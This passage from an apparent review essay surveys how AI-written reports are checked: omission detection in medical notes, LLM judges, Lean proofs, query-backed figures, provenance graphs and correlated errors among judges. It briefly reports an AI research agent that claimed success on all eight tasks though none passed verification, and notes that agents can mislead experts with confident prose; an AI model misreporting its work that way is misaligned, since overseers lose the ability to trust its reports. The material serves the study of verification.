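Most of the candidate omissions may not have been real. To test this, Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.5 reread 40 omissions that the panel had rejected. It judged that 26 were fairly rejected because the fact was immaterial or didn't belong in that kind of note, ten because the note stated the fact elsewhere, and one because the transcript never contained the fact. Only three looked wrongly rejected, and a physician who reviewed ten of the rejections, including those three, overturned none and abstained on two. The panel also confirmed 15.3%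 of the omissions that it rated highly important, almost the same as the 15.7% for highly important candidates of all types.

Alternatively, some omissions may have been real, but the panel couldn't establish them. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 1,295 of the candidates again, this time keeping whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it confirmed 79% instead of 9%. It confirmed at least 63% in every category with enough candidates to measure, including omissions. Two clinicians also judged 13 candidates of various types to be genuine errors, without knowing that the panel had rated them important but rejected them. The clinicians' judgment is weaker evidence than it looks, because they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw.

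The second reading has more support, although the panel could usually tell whether a fact was in the note. It lacked an agreed standard for what the note had to contain, and it was instructed to reject a candidate omission when in doubt. The 6.1% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of candidate omissions that were real. Fox and colleagues report that omissions made up 23% of their confirmed errors, against 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers, and they attribute much of the difference to the reviewing standard. The census also misses omissions that none of the 12 passes proposed.

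### Comparing a document with its full input

In the census, everything a note could have missed was in the transcript. The same is true of a summary of a case file, or a memo that has to cover a data room, the set of documents a company opens to a prospective buyer. In these closed cases, a checker can compare the document with the whole input.

The obvious way to find omissions is to give a model the document and its source and ask what is missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbsenceBench* by deleting about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then giving 14 models both versions. The best model averaged 71 out of 100 on a score that combines the share of missing lines found with the share of reported lines that were really missing. Three of the models scored at least 86 when asked to find inserted lines instead. Fu and colleagues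 suspect that deletions are harder because the models' attention mechanism links each word to other words in the text, and missing text leaves it nothing to link to. Marking where each deletion was raised scores by more than a third.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and ordinary file-comparison software would get a perfect score on the same task. That software is useless for a medical note, which rewords the conversation and rightly leaves most of it out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the census, tests this harder case. It uses notes that contain every fact on a checked list taken from the transcript. The researchers removed one fact from each of 293 copies and added or altered something in 202.

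The researchers then gave the transcript and the note to eight versions of an ordinary LLM judge, a model that reads both and returns a score or a verdict. The judges ranked the flawed note below its complete version 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where 50% is chance. Rewording the instructions and asking eight times instead of once barely helped. Letting the model reason at length closed only about half of the gap to the best method.

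That method replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with many small ones. One model call lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes doubtful or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. A third looks for each fact in the note, and the checker flags the note if any critical fact is missing. A cheaper version lists and checks the facts in a single prompt, which lets the model reason but returns only a score.

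| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge with a yes/no verdict | 42.3% | 32.1% | $0.035 |
| Hand-written judge aimed at omissions | 8.4% | 2.7% | $0.005 |
| List the facts, then check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Listing and checking in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

How the checker combines its verdicts matters as much as the verdicts themselves. On a held-out part of the benchmark, complete notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact in about 38 barely changes the percentage. With the same verdicts and the same false alarm rate, flagging notes below a cut-off percentage caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%. A note reported as having "93% coverage" may therefore still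 lack a critical fact.

Even the best method missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes. Human reviewers may not do much better. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. When the note repeated the removed fact under another heading, one fact-listing method caught none of the 57 cases and the other caught 4. Whether those cases should count is debatable, since a reader of the whole note can often still find the fact.

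Results were less clear on 261 real notes from the census, where the single prompt flagged 85% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 44% of those in which the panel had confirmed no error. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the strict panel had rejected. With a new cut-off chosen on the same notes, the prompt flagged 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5% of those with no confirmed error. Anyone who uses such a checker has to set its cut-off on their own documents.

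The method also depends on deciding which facts are important, and the reviewers in the census disagreed about that. Two leading models that graded the same facts without guidance agreed barely more than they would by chance (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two other graders using a written rubric reached 0.66. A crude checker that skipped this step and expected a note to include all of the roughly 62 facts in its transcript flagged 99% of the complete notes.

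If the city had given its agent a folder of documents that included the electricity price list, this kind of check could reveal that the report never mentions the discount. But if the list was only on the electricity company's website, comparing the report with the folder would not reveal the omission.

### Checklists and expert reports

A policy report is usually an open case, because the fact it lacks could be in any document. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, explain why review is weaker here. They gave models answer keys with either a wrong answer added or a right one removed, and the models noticed the additions six to seven times as often. A reviewer can challenge a wrong answer that is on the page, but to notice a missing one they have to think of it themselves, which whoever wrote the key failed to do.

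Some answer keys followed a rule the models had been told, such as "every word in this list with a double letter". Models that listed the answers poorly could write a program for the rule almost perfectly, and the program produced the full key. Chen and colleagues argue that without such a rule, no review of the key by itself can certify that nothing is missing. Most of the models they tested were small and answered without reasoning first, so newer models may notice more missing answers, but the argument doesn't depend on the model.

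Without a boundary, checkers usually rely on a list of what a report of this kind should contain. The simplest version is a list of required sections. Software can confirm that the heat pump report has a section called "Running costs", but the section may still not mention the discount. A rubric goes further and includes questions about particular content, such as "Does the report state the electricity price behind its savings figure?"

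One good example isn't enough to write a rubric from. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the questions addressed in 3,079 Chinese financial research reports. They sorted the reports into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers, and mostly kept questions that appeared in at least three reports of a type. A typical report covered only 54% of the questions for its type, while three reports together covered 79% and ten covered 96%. A buyer who turns last year's best report into a checklist could therefore miss almost half of the questions that other experts in the field routinely address.

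Wang and colleagues also tested whether a score based on these questions falls when a report omits material. For one question per report, they deleted every passage that answered it. The average score on that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge model and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. Padding the reports with irrelevant or duplicated text did not detectably raise the scores. Reports by ten AI agents scored between 49 and 60 out of 100 with the first judge and between 42 and 51 with the second. These scores don't show that the reports lacked something their readers needed, since a typical expert report also skips nearly half of the questions.

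A high score wouldn't rule out a serious omission either. RubricAtlas drops requirements that apply to only one company, because the same questions have to work for every report of a type. A rubric based on ten earlier reports on heating subsidies would probably include a question about electricity prices, so it could catch the missing discount. But it would not include a question about whether this city plans to connect 3,000 of the flats to a district heating network in two years. The score also measures only whether an analysis is present, so a wrong comparison can earn full marks.

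Criteria written for a single task can include such local questions, but they take more work. Wu and colleagues prepared 1,099 criteria for 40 research tasks. Of these criteria, 669 were about meeting the request, including covering what it required. Language models drafted the criteria, and people revised and added to them before the evaluation began. The evaluator using these criteria agreed with human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of reports. This is good evidence that it can pick the better report, but it doesn't show how many omissions the criteria would catch.

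AI-written reports are a poor source of criteria for finding omissions. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) describes a checklist for sales research with 90 questions based on expertise and company data, and 83 more that a model generated by analysing reports from three AI systems. If all three systems' reports omit a subject, the 83 questions probably do too.

### Searching a second time

A second search can look for omissions without using a checklist. An agent that has the research question but hasn't seen the report collects its own evidence, and a checker compares that evidence with what the first search found. Anything important that only the second search found is a possible omission.

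The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both searches missed, using the method by which ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the first search finds *a* relevant studies, the second finds *b*, and *m* studies appear in both, then

estimated total = *a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose the first agent finds 20 trials of heat pumps in rented homes, the second finds 25, and 15 of these are the same trials. The estimated total is 20 × 25 / 15, or about 33. The two agents found 30 different trials between them, so about three are probably still missing.

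The formula assumes that the searches are independent. Two agents that use the same search engine and similar models will tend to find the same trials and miss the same ones. This makes *m* too large and the estimated total too small, so the result looks most reassuring when the second search has added least. Using another company's model, a different search engine and a librarian's list of specialist databases would help, but nobody can confirm that the searches are fully independent.

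No published test appears to measure how many omissions a second search finds in AI-written reports. The nearest evidence, which is indirect, comes from the RubricAtlas experiments. Agents that ran more searches on the same task tended to write more complete reports, but the correlation was weak (0.26 with one judge and 0.18 with the other). Searching more may just turn up more of the same material.

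An easier precaution is to make the report state its limits. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert-style reports, found that AI systems scored particularly low on scope, because they often didn't make clear what they had covered, left out and assumed. The council's staff could act in ten minutes on a sentence like "We did not check which electricity price the trial used." But an agent can only write that sentence if it knows that it didn't check the price.

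## Documents written so that a machine can check them

The checks described so far start with finished prose and look for evidence that it is right. An author can instead attach to each statement something that a simple program can test. For the claim that 62% of tenants would accept a heat pump, this could be an instruction that counts the answers in the survey file. The checker runs it and compares the result with the claim, so it doesn't have to guess where the number came from. This means more work for the writer and less for the reader, which is worthwhile when the writer is software.

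### What a proof assistant does

Mathematics has the strictest version of this arrangement. A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, where every statement has one exact meaning. Lean's core, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by the rules of logic from axioms, definitions or results that the kernel has already accepted. It rejects a proof if even one step doesn't follow, including a proof with a million steps.

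A referee has to read every page of a 300-page proof on paper, because a mistake on any of them could ruin the conclusion. If the proof is in Lean, the kernel checks every step, and the referee reads only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, which don't get longer when the proof does. The computer's work still grows, but Ding and colleagues note that each check takes little computation and that persuasive writing can't make the kernel accept a wrong proof. The referee therefore doesn't need to consider whether a professor or an unreliable language model wrote the proof.

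People still have to check that the formal statement matches what the author meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version requires two whole numbers instead of two primes, the proof takes one line and the kernel correctly accepts it. A theorem can also assume so much that it applies to nothing. Any claim about every number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3 is true, because there are no such numbers. Lean also lets authors add their own axioms or leave a placeholder for a missing step, so a careful reader has Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on.

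The first of these mistakes matters more now that language models translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements in bulk. Ding and colleagues point out that the kernel can't check whether a translation is faithful.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean versions. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of the 372.

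OpenAI warned that the results without Lean versions could contain errors, and it found some within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

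The kernel would reject an argument that depends on a wrong sign, so the three withdrawn manuscripts probably had no complete Lean proof. It would also reject a proof that needs a hypothesis the author forgot to state. But it can't check citations or whether the written paper describes the same theorem as the Lean file. A person still has to confirm that the two match, and someone who reads only the paper is relying on that match.

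The 17 corrections are about 2% of the manuscripts, but they are weak evidence of the true error rate. OpenAI found the problems in its own audit, and one day isn't long enough for outside mathematicians to read hundreds of papers.

Formalising a result can take less time than finding it. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to develop a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. This is only one case and may not be typical. OpenAI plans to add more Lean versions, and the missing ones may be in fields where Lean doesn't yet have the necessary definitions.

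A Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted said the release includes solutions to "hundreds" of open questions, but that the group has not endorsed the findings.

Most documents can't use Lean this way. Whether heat pumps save tenants money, for example, depends on what happens in the flats, so it can't be proved from axioms. A report can still divide the work in the same way, with a program testing every step and people checking only what the steps are supposed to mean.

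### A query behind every number

Numbers are the easiest place to start, because many come from a database. A query is an exact instruction to a database, such as "count the flats in the register whose status is 'rented'". *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (Singh and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that writes business reports from a company's data and stores a query for every headline figure.

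A language model plans each report as a set of views, each with key figures, a chart and a table. For every key figure it writes the steps of the calculation and, separately, an evidence query that should give the same value. An ordinary program with no language model in it runs the evidence query and compares the two results:

difference between the two values / the larger value ≤ 0.01

The system allows a gap of 1% because the two calculations use different steps and may round differently. In the heat pump report, a total of $3.2 million would fail if the query returned $2.4 million, a gap of 25%. A count of 8,000 flats would pass if the query returned 7,950.

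If one key figure fails, the system hides the whole view, and if no view passes, it hides the report. It keeps the steps for the views that pass and reruns them when the data change, without using the language model. The chart, table and key figures in a view all use the same rows, so they can't contradict one another, though two different views still could.

Singh and Sharma state the limit: "Verification guards arithmetic faithfulness, not definitional correctness." Suppose the subsidy applies only to private landlords, but the query counts every flat with a tenant, including the council's own. The query returns 8,000, which matches the report, so the number passes. A separate evidence query doesn't help much, because the same model writes both calculations and can use the same wrong definition in both.

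Somebody therefore has to read the definitions. The system helps by showing the query behind each figure, although few council officials can read queries. Many companies keep an approved list of definitions for terms such as "active customer", but Singh and Sharma chose not to use one so that the system could start work on any dataset. They suggest combining the two approaches later. This could save a lot of reading in a report like the one on heat pumps, since most of its 150 numbers probably depend on a few definitions, such as "rented flat" and "annual saving".

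Hiding a failed figure is better than printing it, but readers don't learn that anything is missing. If the query for running costs fails, the council sees a report that leaves them out, and readers find this kind of omission the hardest to notice.

The evidence that the system works in practice is limited to seven reports it produced from one customer's accounting data, which had ten tables. Singh and Sharma had no correct answers to compare the reports with, and they don't say how many figures the check withheld.

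### How Vibe-Trading and FinNextAssist differ

Two other systems for financial research attach different evidence to a number and treat failures differently.

| System | What comes with a number | What the system tests | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Sharma's | A database query | Whether the query gives the same value within 1% | It hides the view |
| Vibe-Trading | A reference to the calculation that produced it | Whether that calculation contains the value | It tries to repair the answer, then removes the figure or gives a fallback answer |
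| FinNextAssist | A correctness rule and a trail back to the source | Whether the value and its source satisfy the rule | It revises the item up to twice, then marks it "unsupported" |

*Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a workspace for AI agents that research trading strategies. The agents run many backtests, which simulate a strategy on past prices, so a report can easily attribute one run's result to another. Each number must therefore be linked to a particular run or tool call, and a matching number anywhere else doesn't count as evidence. If the agent derives a number from others, each of those numbers needs its own evidence. As with the tracing checker for research papers, files that the model wrote don't count as evidence.

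The developers tested these rules on 24 claims about two backtests. Eight claims were correct, eight gave the other backtest's value, and eight gave a value from neither backtest. The full check accepted the eight correct claims and rejected the other 16. A version that ignored which backtest a value came from accepted all eight claims that gave the other backtest's value. A version that ignored the files the backtests produced rejected all eight correct claims.

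This shows that both rules are necessary, but not how often the check would fail in real reports. All 24 claims named the intended run. If an agent points to the homeowner survey while writing about tenants, the number will match that survey and probably pass the check.

The check can also be too strict. In four trials with a real model, every saved result was correct, but only one answer reached the user complete. Two answers lost figures that the check marked as unsupported, and in the fourth the agent declined to confirm results it had calculated and saved correctly. Two of the saved reports also mislabelled an option's daily theta, the value it loses each day, as annual. A reader relying on that label would underestimate the loss by a factor of several hundred. The developers acknowledge that the check doesn't guarantee that unit labels or financial interpretations are correct.

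*FINNEXTASSIST* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes long company analyses. Before the agent starts work, a planning step gives each item in the report a correctness rule. Some items need an exact match with a filing, some need a formula to hold, and others need the right date or source. Ordinary code does the arithmetic and converts currencies. A final step also checks that related figures agree, for example that the parts of a total add up to it.

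Marking an item "unsupported" seems the best way to handle a failure, because the reader can see what is missing and look for it. But Li and colleagues didn't test this rule. Their experiments removed other parts of the system or changed the language model, so nobody knows how often the label is correct, or how many wrong items don't get it.

FinNextAssist's results show that rules of this kind can help with calculation, where code can test whether a ratio is right. On a benchmark of analyses of 64 companies, it scored 75.0 out of 100 on calculation, 30 points above Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research, the strongest rival overall. Code can't test whether an interpretation is right, such as an explanation of why a share price moved. On interpretation, FinNextAssist scored 20.9, only 2.8 points above the model it is built on when that model could search the web.

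### Links between claims and evidence

Most sentences in a report don't report numbers, and for these the nearest equivalent of a query is a provenance record, which shows where a statement came from. W3C PROV is a web standard for such records, but according to Rasheed and colleagues it shows how a system produced an output, not why a claim in that output is correct. Ordinary logs may likewise show that an agent opened a paper, but not which sentence of the report it used the paper for.

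Rasheed and colleagues propose that the agent build a graph while it writes. Every source (with the relevant excerpt), step of reasoning and claim is a point in the graph. Labelled links show whether one point supports, contradicts or refines another, or is a precondition for it. With the five heat pump trials that disagreed, the claim "Heat pumps save tenants money" would have three supporting links, one refining link and one contradicting link. A program could hold the claim back until the report has a sentence linked to the trial that found no savings.

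They define four measures for such a graph:

- Coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to sources.
- Soundness is the share of citations where the source really implies the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to check a claim, using only the claim, its path and its sources.

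A report is auditable if checking it takes much less effort than writing it and doesn't require rerunning experiments or reconstructing the reasoning from logs.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures by comparing two ways of answering a question from the same four sources. Coverage is 0.33, soundness 0.25 and contradiction transparency 0 without a graph, and all three are 1.0 with one. They constructed the example, so it is not evidence that a real agent would do as well.

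One response to the objection that graphs take too many resources is that automated checks on a graph take milliseconds per claim. This is plausible for coverage, because a program only has to see whether a path exists. Soundness is harder to check because the program has to decide whether an excerpt implies a claim. This is the same task as the support check, and it produces the same misses and false alarms. Measuring contradiction transparency requires a list of all the conflicts among the sources, which somebody has to find first. The agent also writes the reasoning steps, and they may not describe how it reached its conclusion.

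A graph would still save readers work by letting them go straight to the excerpt behind a sentence. It would also let a program block any claim that has no path to a source. Ding and colleagues describe an audit that supports strict blocking. In that audit, a research agent with only written instructions reported success on all eight of its tasks, although none had passed verification. Reported success matched verified success only when the system itself enforced the checks.

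Existing systems are narrower than this proposal. Mathematicians and AI companies use Lean, Singh and Sharma's system has a live customer, and Vibe-Trading and FinNextAssist are working research systems whose checks have had small or partial tests. Some tools for AI agents also record actions and decisions. In one narrow field, provenance for each claim is older than language models. The Robot Scientist, an automated laboratory for yeast genetics that began about two decades ago, logged its hypotheses and their provenance in machine-readable form. The graph for ordinary research reports, with its four measures, is still a design.

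### Ranking the evidence, and what researchers release

Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of evidence by how well passing a check guarantees that a claim is true and by how hard it is for an AI system to pass without being right. The last column of the table applies their ranking to the heat pump report.

| Rank | What decides whether a claim passes | Nearest equivalent in the heat pump report |
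|---|---|---|
| 1 | A formal proof | None |
| 2 | A test that a computer runs | Numbers that come with a query or code |
| 3 | A physical measurement or a simulation | Electricity meters in the flats |
| 4 | A cited source | The 200 cited sentences |
| 5 | A substitute score, often from a trained model | A model trained to score reports |
| 6 | A human expert's judgment | A housing specialist's opinion |
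| 7 | Weak signals, such as agreement between AI agents | Several agents that approve the report |
| 8 | The model's own opinion | The agent's statement that its report is correct |

A human expert ranks below a citation check because an agent can mislead a person with confident prose. The ranking is reasonable as a measure of how hard each check is to fool, but it would be a poor guide to which checks to choose, because the checks that are hardest to fool also answer the narrowest questions. The specialist in the sixth row might notice that the report leaves out the cost of installation, which no check in the first four rows would catch.

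Most AI research agents rely on evidence from the lower half of the table. The survey found nine systems that feed their own results back into their next step. An outside measurement decided the next step in only one of them, a materials laboratory system called CAMEO, which was built before language model agents existed.

An outsider can run the stronger tests only if the authors release what those tests need. Of the surveyed systems, 83% released code but only 38% released random seeds or execution traces. A random seed fixes the chance choices in a run so that someone else can repeat it, and a trace is a log of what the system did. With the code alone, an outsider who gets a different result can't tell whether the paper is wrong or the run came out differently by chance. A rule like Vibe-Trading's, which ties each number to a particular run, can't work without a record of the runs.

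The survey counted only 24 systems, and they aren't a random sample. One person classified them, and a second person who reclassified ten from their abstracts agreed on 90% of the labels for released materials, but only 50% to 60% for other categories. Ding and colleagues didn't try to run the released code, so the share of systems that outsiders could reproduce may be below 38%. Anyone who commissions a report should ask for the queries, data and traces before the work begins, because nobody can recover a trace that the system didn't record.

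## How far a language model's verdict can be trusted

Software can determine whether a reference exists or a multiplication is right. Most other checks depend on a language model's judgment, such as whether a passage supports a sentence or whether a missing fact matters. The case for relying on an LLM judge is that it reads the whole document without tiring and can find errors that experts miss, as happened with the specialists who changed their answers after reading agents' evidence.

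### Reading everything without tiring

A model may use a text less well as it gets longer, even when it receives every word. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Chinese financial documents with planted errors. It scored them from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged errors that were real. The score fell from about 40 on documents of 2,500 words to 17 on documents of 50,200 words. The best model tested was GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer models may decline less.

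Newer judges still have trouble with long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with experts on documents that averaged about 9,250 tokens. In one task, experts ranked competing scientific surveys by structure. GPT-5.2 agreed with them on 42% of pairs without a rubric, 72% with a rubric, and 15% with both a rubric and a reference text. These figures don't carry over to claim checks, because which document is better is a vaguer question than whether a source supports a sentence. But they show that a sensible change to a judge's instructions can make its verdicts much worse.

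Irrelevant details can change a model's verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order of two answers changed 14.7% of the choices made by one of the stronger judges. A judge can also make mostly one kind of error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes one that checked whether answers contained the required elements. It marked 10.4% of the absent elements as present but only 0.1% of the present ones as absent, so a reader could trust its flags much more than its passes. Even consistent judges can disagree with each other. When two such judges graded AI-written research papers, one passed twice as many as the other.

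A language model judge can find more errors than people do but also raise more false alarms. In the test by He and colleagues, GPT-4o found 52% to 79% of the planted errors, depending on their type, while human reviewers found 44% to 61%. But only 28% to 43% of GPT-4o's flags were correct, compared with 83% to 85% of the human reviewers' flags. GPT-4o had also written the planted errors, which may have made them easier for it to find. Newer models seem to raise fewer false alarms, but the share of errors caught by the best and worst reviewers of scientific papers differed by about 50 percentage points.

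### Two checkers that miss the same errors

A common way to make up for an unreliable checker is to add a second one. Suppose that two checkers each miss 20% of the 30 wrong sentences in the heat pump report, or six each. If their misses are unrelated, the second checker will miss 20% of the six errors that got past the first, so together they miss 4% of the errors, or about one. If they always miss the same sentences, the second checker catches nothing new and all six errors remain.

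Real pairs fall in between. If *m* is the share of errors that each checker misses, and *r* is the correlation between their misses (0 if the misses are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), then

share missed by both = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

| Correlation between misses | Share of errors that both miss | Errors missed out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1.2 |
| 0.21 | 7% | 2.2 |
| 0.56 | 13% | 3.9 |
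| 1 | 20% | 6 |

This assumes the reader looks at everything either checker flags. If each checker also flags 27 of the 270 correct sentences, she will have to dismiss up to 54 false alarms instead of the 27 from one checker.

The middle rows use correlations from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested judges on choosing the better of two answers. The average correlation was 0.21 for ten judges that run on five small open models. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each of these three was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Correlations may differ when judges check a document.

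Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into a number of independent judges:

effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

By this formula, the three large models carry as much information as 1.4 independent judges, and the ten small ones as much as 3.5. Choosing models from different companies didn't help, since their errors were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). Large and small models shared few mistakes, but the small ones were right only about two-thirds of the time. Adding five small models to six large ones raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT, Claude and Grok together reached 93.3% without any small models.

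*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an even larger loss on a task close to the support check, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nine older models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Some of the sentences are hard for people too, but that explains only a small part of the shortfall.

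When language models are wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Using better models may not fix this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common. Approval from five models may therefore give a reader little more assurance than approval from one good model.

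### When an extra check is worth its price

*VStress* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated how the gain from repeated checks shrinks as the checks share more errors. Each check was wrong about 35% of the time, and the majority of five decided. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on right items and on wrong items, so guessing scores 50%. With independent errors, five votes scored 11 points more than one. The gain fell to 6 points when the other four checks copied the first on half of the items, and to zero when they copied it on every item. Voting lowered the score if each check was wrong more often than right. At an error rate of 65%, the majority scored 12 points below a single check.

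They also compared pairs of checks.

| Second check | Overlap in errors | Extra information gained |
|---|---|---|
| The same model again | 0.78 | 0.013 |
| Another model from the same family | 0.54 | 0.046 |
| A model from another family | 0.32 | 0.091 |

Asking the same model again added about a seventh as much as asking a model from another family. The paper's other measures of association rise where the overlap falls, which is hard to reconcile, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact values. The result also seems to conflict with the finding that large models from different companies make correlated errors. Hu and colleagues warn against judging models' independence by who made them, and recommend measuring the overlap between the checks one plans to use.

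Their rule for assigning extra checks does this. It needs a calibration set, meaning items whose right answers somebody already knows. From these it estimates how much each available check would add to the verdicts already in hand, then ranks the checks:

priority = (expected new information − margin for uncertainty) / cost

The rule runs the check with the highest priority next. It stops when one answer is probable enough, and leaves the item undecided if the budget runs out or no remaining check is useful enough to justify the resources it would use. If the verdicts in use start to look different from those in the calibration set, the rule replaces its learned priorities with a fixed procedure.

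Hu and colleagues compared three ways of spending about 5,120 calls.

| Policy | Checks per item | Items covered | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check each | 1 | 5,120 | 60.5% |
| Five checks each | 5 | 1,024 | 63.8% |
| The rule | 3.4 | 1,497 | 65.4% |

The rule scored higher than a fixed five checks per item and covered more items. But checking each item once covered more than three times as many items as the rule and scored only five points lower. All three scores are close to what guessing would give, and much of the study relies on simulated verdicts. The idea is sound for the few sentences that a decision depends on, but the size of the gain on real reports is unknown.

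### Twenty documents out of 4,772

Two judges can also fail together because they read the same misleading evidence. A judge's verdicts depend heavily on what it is shown. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving a judge the source document improved its verdicts on all eleven benchmarks, and helped most with errors that can't be found by reading the answer alone.

Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, describes what happens when the evidence a verifier checks against is incomplete. The Pilsudski Institute in New York uses an AI research assistant to search its archive of 17,807 documents. One search tool fetched at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)", even for 1920, when the archive held 4,772 documents for that year. The search had worked, but the program that turned its result into text left out the limit. The assistant had no other way to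 learn of the missing documents, and neither did a verifier that compared the assistant's answer with the tool's output.

Jeffries rewrote the output to say that it showed the first 20 of 4,772 documents and did not list the other 4,752. He then gave three verifiers the false answer that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920, with either the old wording or the new. He did the same for searches that covered only part of a long text and for page numbers that were only estimates. The verifiers accepted the false answers 90 times out of 90 with the old wording and rejected them 90 times out of 90 with the new. The assistants' own unsupported claims also fell sharply in all three cases. For cut-off result lists, they fell from 62% of answers to none.

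Clearer wording hardly helped with a fourth kind of failure. The archive numbers its documents and its page scans separately, and assistants cited document numbers as scan numbers. After the tool labelled the numbers, they still did so in 94% of answers. Jeffries concludes that the software itself has to reject the wrong kind of number.

A further test shows what the verifiers had needed. It used two verdicts on each of 46 false answers that assistants had written from the old wording.

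| Question to the verifier | False answers accepted, tool output only | False answers accepted, with the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence support the answer? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The verifiers needed to have the missing facts and to be asked whether the claim was correct. Even a perfect judge will therefore approve a false count if it checks only whether the agent's own search results support it. For example, if the agent's search tool cuts off a list and returns "20 trials", a second agent with the same tool will confirm that there are 20.

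Jeffries chose cases from faults he already knew about in one system, so the percentages don't show how common such faults are. The assistants also had to answer after a single search, and the new wording included some instructions on how to treat the result. Still, the fix takes little work. Anyone who runs a research agent can compare what each tool did with what the model reads in the tool's output.

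### An analyser that claimed too much

Models also explain what went wrong. Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, audited a research agent that comes with a finance benchmark. The agent failed 20 of its 27 attempts at nine test questions. An analyser running on Claude Sonnet 5 read the log of each failed attempt and named the fault. Four models read the same 20 logs without seeing the analyser's output, and their diagnoses matched the analyser's in 75 of 80 comparisons. The four agreed with one another about as often.

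The analyser was less reliable at identifying causes. On a question about the casino company Caesars, it wrote that correcting one decision would fix every later figure, but in another attempt the agent had made that decision correctly and still failed all eight checks. When Galeone and colleagues gave the analyser the same input twice, it listed nine kinds of failure the first time and eight the second, and some of the kinds differed between the lists. In a separate set of repeated runs, the analyser and a stronger model variously blamed one mistake involving an out-of-date Amazon filing on the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions or its overall design.

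The analyser and one of the four readers treated a question as faulty, and their agreement also misled Galeone and colleagues for a while. But in one attempt the agent's search had returned the document with the answer, and the agent had used other figures.

The study's LLM judge, which decided only whether an answer met each criterion, was far more consistent. It voted three times on each criterion, and its votes split on 4 of 1,080. Galeone and colleagues point out that this shows consistency but not accuracy, since they didn't compare the judge with a person or a second model. Narrow questions seem to get more consistent answers than requests for an explanation, although this evidence comes from only one agent and nine questions. A reader should check a model's explanation of an error against the log before relying on it.

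### How often a passing verdict is right

A language model's scores don't show how many of the answers it passes are wrong. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied a system in which one model answers questions about financial reports and revises each answer until another model scores it highly enough. Rules that released answers after consistently high scores either broke a 5% limit on errors or released at most 1.3% of the answers.

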